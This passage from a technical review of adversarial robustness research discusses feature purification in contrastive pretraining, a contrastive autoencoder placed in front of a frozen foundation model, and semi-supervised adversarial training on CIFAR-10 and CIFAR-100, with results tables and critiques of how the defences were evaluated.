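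Clean training does not discourage mixing, because the inactive features of an unaltered input are zero and a mixed unit can contribute exactly what a purified one would. The two differ under attack, when the inactive features become non-zero. In contrastive pretraining, this difference appears almost entirely in pairs of different images. Two views of one image have the same inactive features, so when the loss multiplies their feature vectors together, a change to one of these features is multiplied by zero and has no effect. In a different image the same feature may be active, and the change then alters the similarity.

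Let $L_0$ and $L_\epsilon$ be the new classifier's clean and adversarial losses after clean training of its output layer. Apart from small error terms, Xing and colleagues prove that

$$L_\epsilon-L_0\gg\epsilon\sqrt{k}\ \ \text{for some minimisers of the clean pretraining loss},$$

$$L_\epsilon-L_0=\Theta(\epsilon\sqrt{k})\ \ \text{for adversarial minimisers whose units are all purified}.$$

Here $\Theta$ means "of the same order as". The first result holds for both supervised and contrastive pretraining, so it doesn't favor pretraining without labels. It shows that some of the best solutions are fragile, but not that training will find them. The second result assumes complete purification, whereas the theorem for supervised adversarial training allows a small share of mixed units. The new task must also use the same matrix $M$, that is, the same hidden features.

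The theory does not cover reconstruction. Small reconstruction networks do mix features, and Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduced this mixing. But a proof for autoencoders would have to show that the adversarial reconstruction loss separates the features a classifier needs, and the eleven-coordinate example suggests that the loss may not do so.

Experiments on CIFAR-10 agree with the broad prediction. Xing and colleagues replaced the last layer of a ResNet-18 and measured accuracy under PGD at 8/255:

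| Pretraining | New last layer | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | clean | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Clean | adversarial | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Adversarial contrastive | clean | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| Adversarial contrastive | adversarial | 80.7% | 46.2% |
| Adversarial supervised | clean | 84.7% | 42.9% |

Adversarially training the last layer did not make up for a fragile encoder, even though it lowered clean accuracy by nearly 48 points, whereas a robust encoder reached 39% without further adversarial training. Earlier theory by Wen and Li had shown that randomly masking the input can also purify features in contrastive learning, but in Xing and colleagues' tests such augmentation did little for robustness on its own. Masking alone may therefore not protect a masked autoencoder.

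### Protecting a model without retraining it

Adversarial pretraining is expensive. Xing and colleagues cite 20 hours for adversarially training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, against one hour for clean training. For a foundation model, a large pretrained network that many users adapt to their own tasks, the cost may be prohibitive. Liu and colleagues, whose proposition showed that good reconstruction under attack does not ensure good classification, leave such a model frozen and train a small autoencoder to process its input. The training loss is

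$$\|g(f(x))-x\|_2^2+\lambda\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L_{\mathrm{con}}\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{con}}$ rewards the encoder for keeping the features of a perturbed image close to those of the original and away from those of other images. No labels enter until users train a new last layer on the foundation model, normally with clean images.

Liu and colleagues justify the contrastive term with a bound on how much an attack can raise the classification loss:

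$$\text{rise in loss}\ \le\ \Lambda\sqrt{2-2\tau\big(\ln(N+1)-L_{\mathrm{con}}\big)} .$$

$N$ is the number of other images in the comparison, $\tau$ is the temperature, and $\Lambda$ limits how fast the classification loss can change with the features. The square root comes from the distance between two unit vectors, which is $\sqrt{2-2s}$ if their cosine similarity is $s$. But in the finished system, the features still pass through the decoder and the unprotected foundation model. If those networks are fragile, $\Lambda$ is large and the bound is weak.

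In the tests, the foundation model was a large masked autoencoder, and attacks on the whole system used perturbations of up to 8/255. The baselines included an autoencoder trained only to reconstruct and one trained against attacks on its reconstruction.

| Placed before the model | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.6% | 1.2% | 5.1% | 9.8% |
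| Plain autoencoder | 90.9% | 5.0% | 6.9% | 18.5% |
| Adversarial reconstruction | 88.0% | 7.7% | 13.4% | 23.5% |
| Adversarial contrastive | 79.3% | 40.3% | 66.1% | 18.3% |

Under PGD on CIFAR-10, the contrastive term made a large difference, and attacking the reconstruction made almost none. But the AutoAttack results cast doubt on the evaluation. AutoAttack is meant to be much stronger than 20-step PGD, yet every model on CIFAR-10, including the undefended one, was more accurate under AutoAttack than under PGD, so AutoAttack evidently did not work as intended there. On CIFAR-100, where AutoAttack was stronger than PGD against the new defence, the contrastive version did no better than the plain autoencoder and worse than adversarial reconstruction.

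With the contrastive defence, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 48.0% after ten PGD steps to 40.3% after 20, so longer attacks would probably lower it further. Liu and colleagues also trained against a one-step attack, and Mądry and colleagues' networks had overfitted to such an attack at large perturbation budgets. A stronger evaluation may therefore reduce the reported gain considerably. On a two-class version of CIFAR-10, adversarially fine-tuning the whole foundation model gave 95% accuracy under PGD, compared with 80% for the contrastive defence with a last layer trained on clean images.

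Other recent defences do retrain the encoder. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* combines two adversarially fine-tuned encoders with a third trained only on clean local data to preserve clean accuracy. The adversarial fine-tuning includes a classification loss, so the robustness comes partly from labels. FARE needs no labels because its target is the encoder's own earlier output. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* argues that applying FARE to data from the task itself helps the encoder keep what matters for the task and filter out the attacker's signal.

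### Unlabelled images in supervised adversarial training

Research on label-free pretraining is easy to confuse with a different use of unlabelled images. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, do not pretrain an encoder on a label-free task. They train a classifier adversarially, and unlabelled images supply additional examples. Their starting point is that a classifier's error under attack is at most its ordinary error plus the chance that an attack changes its prediction:

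$$\text{adversarial error}\ \le\ \text{clean error}+\mathbb{P}\big[\text{some allowed }\delta\text{ changes the predicted class}\big].$$

Only the clean error depends on true labels. One version of the method penalises differences between the class probabilities predicted for an unlabelled image and for its perturbed copy. Another trains an ordinary classifier on the few labelled images, uses it to guess labels for the rest, and then runs standard adversarial training using those guesses.

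For two Gaussian classes in $d$ dimensions, Uesato and colleagues prove that one labelled example and a number of unlabelled examples proportional to $\epsilon^2\sqrt d$ are enough for a robust error of at most 1%. The noise must be small enough for a single labelled example to give useful guesses. Fully supervised training needs the same number of examples, up to a constant factor.

On CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, their method raised accuracy under a 20-step attack at 8/255 from 32.5% to 54.1% by adding up to 32,000 unlabelled images. Using the true labels for those images raised it only to 55.5%. Robust training can therefore work with few human labels, but the guessed labels still train the network to separate classes throughout training. The result is no evidence that an encoder that has never learned to separate classes would be robust.

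The two approaches can also work together. *Robust Pre-Training by Adversarial Contrastive Learning* reports that, with labels for only 1% of CIFAR-10, a method of this type reached 30.5% robust accuracy on its own and 50.7% after adversarial contrastive pretraining. Much of the improvement came from better guessed labels, as pretraining raised their accuracy from 37.7% to 86.7%.
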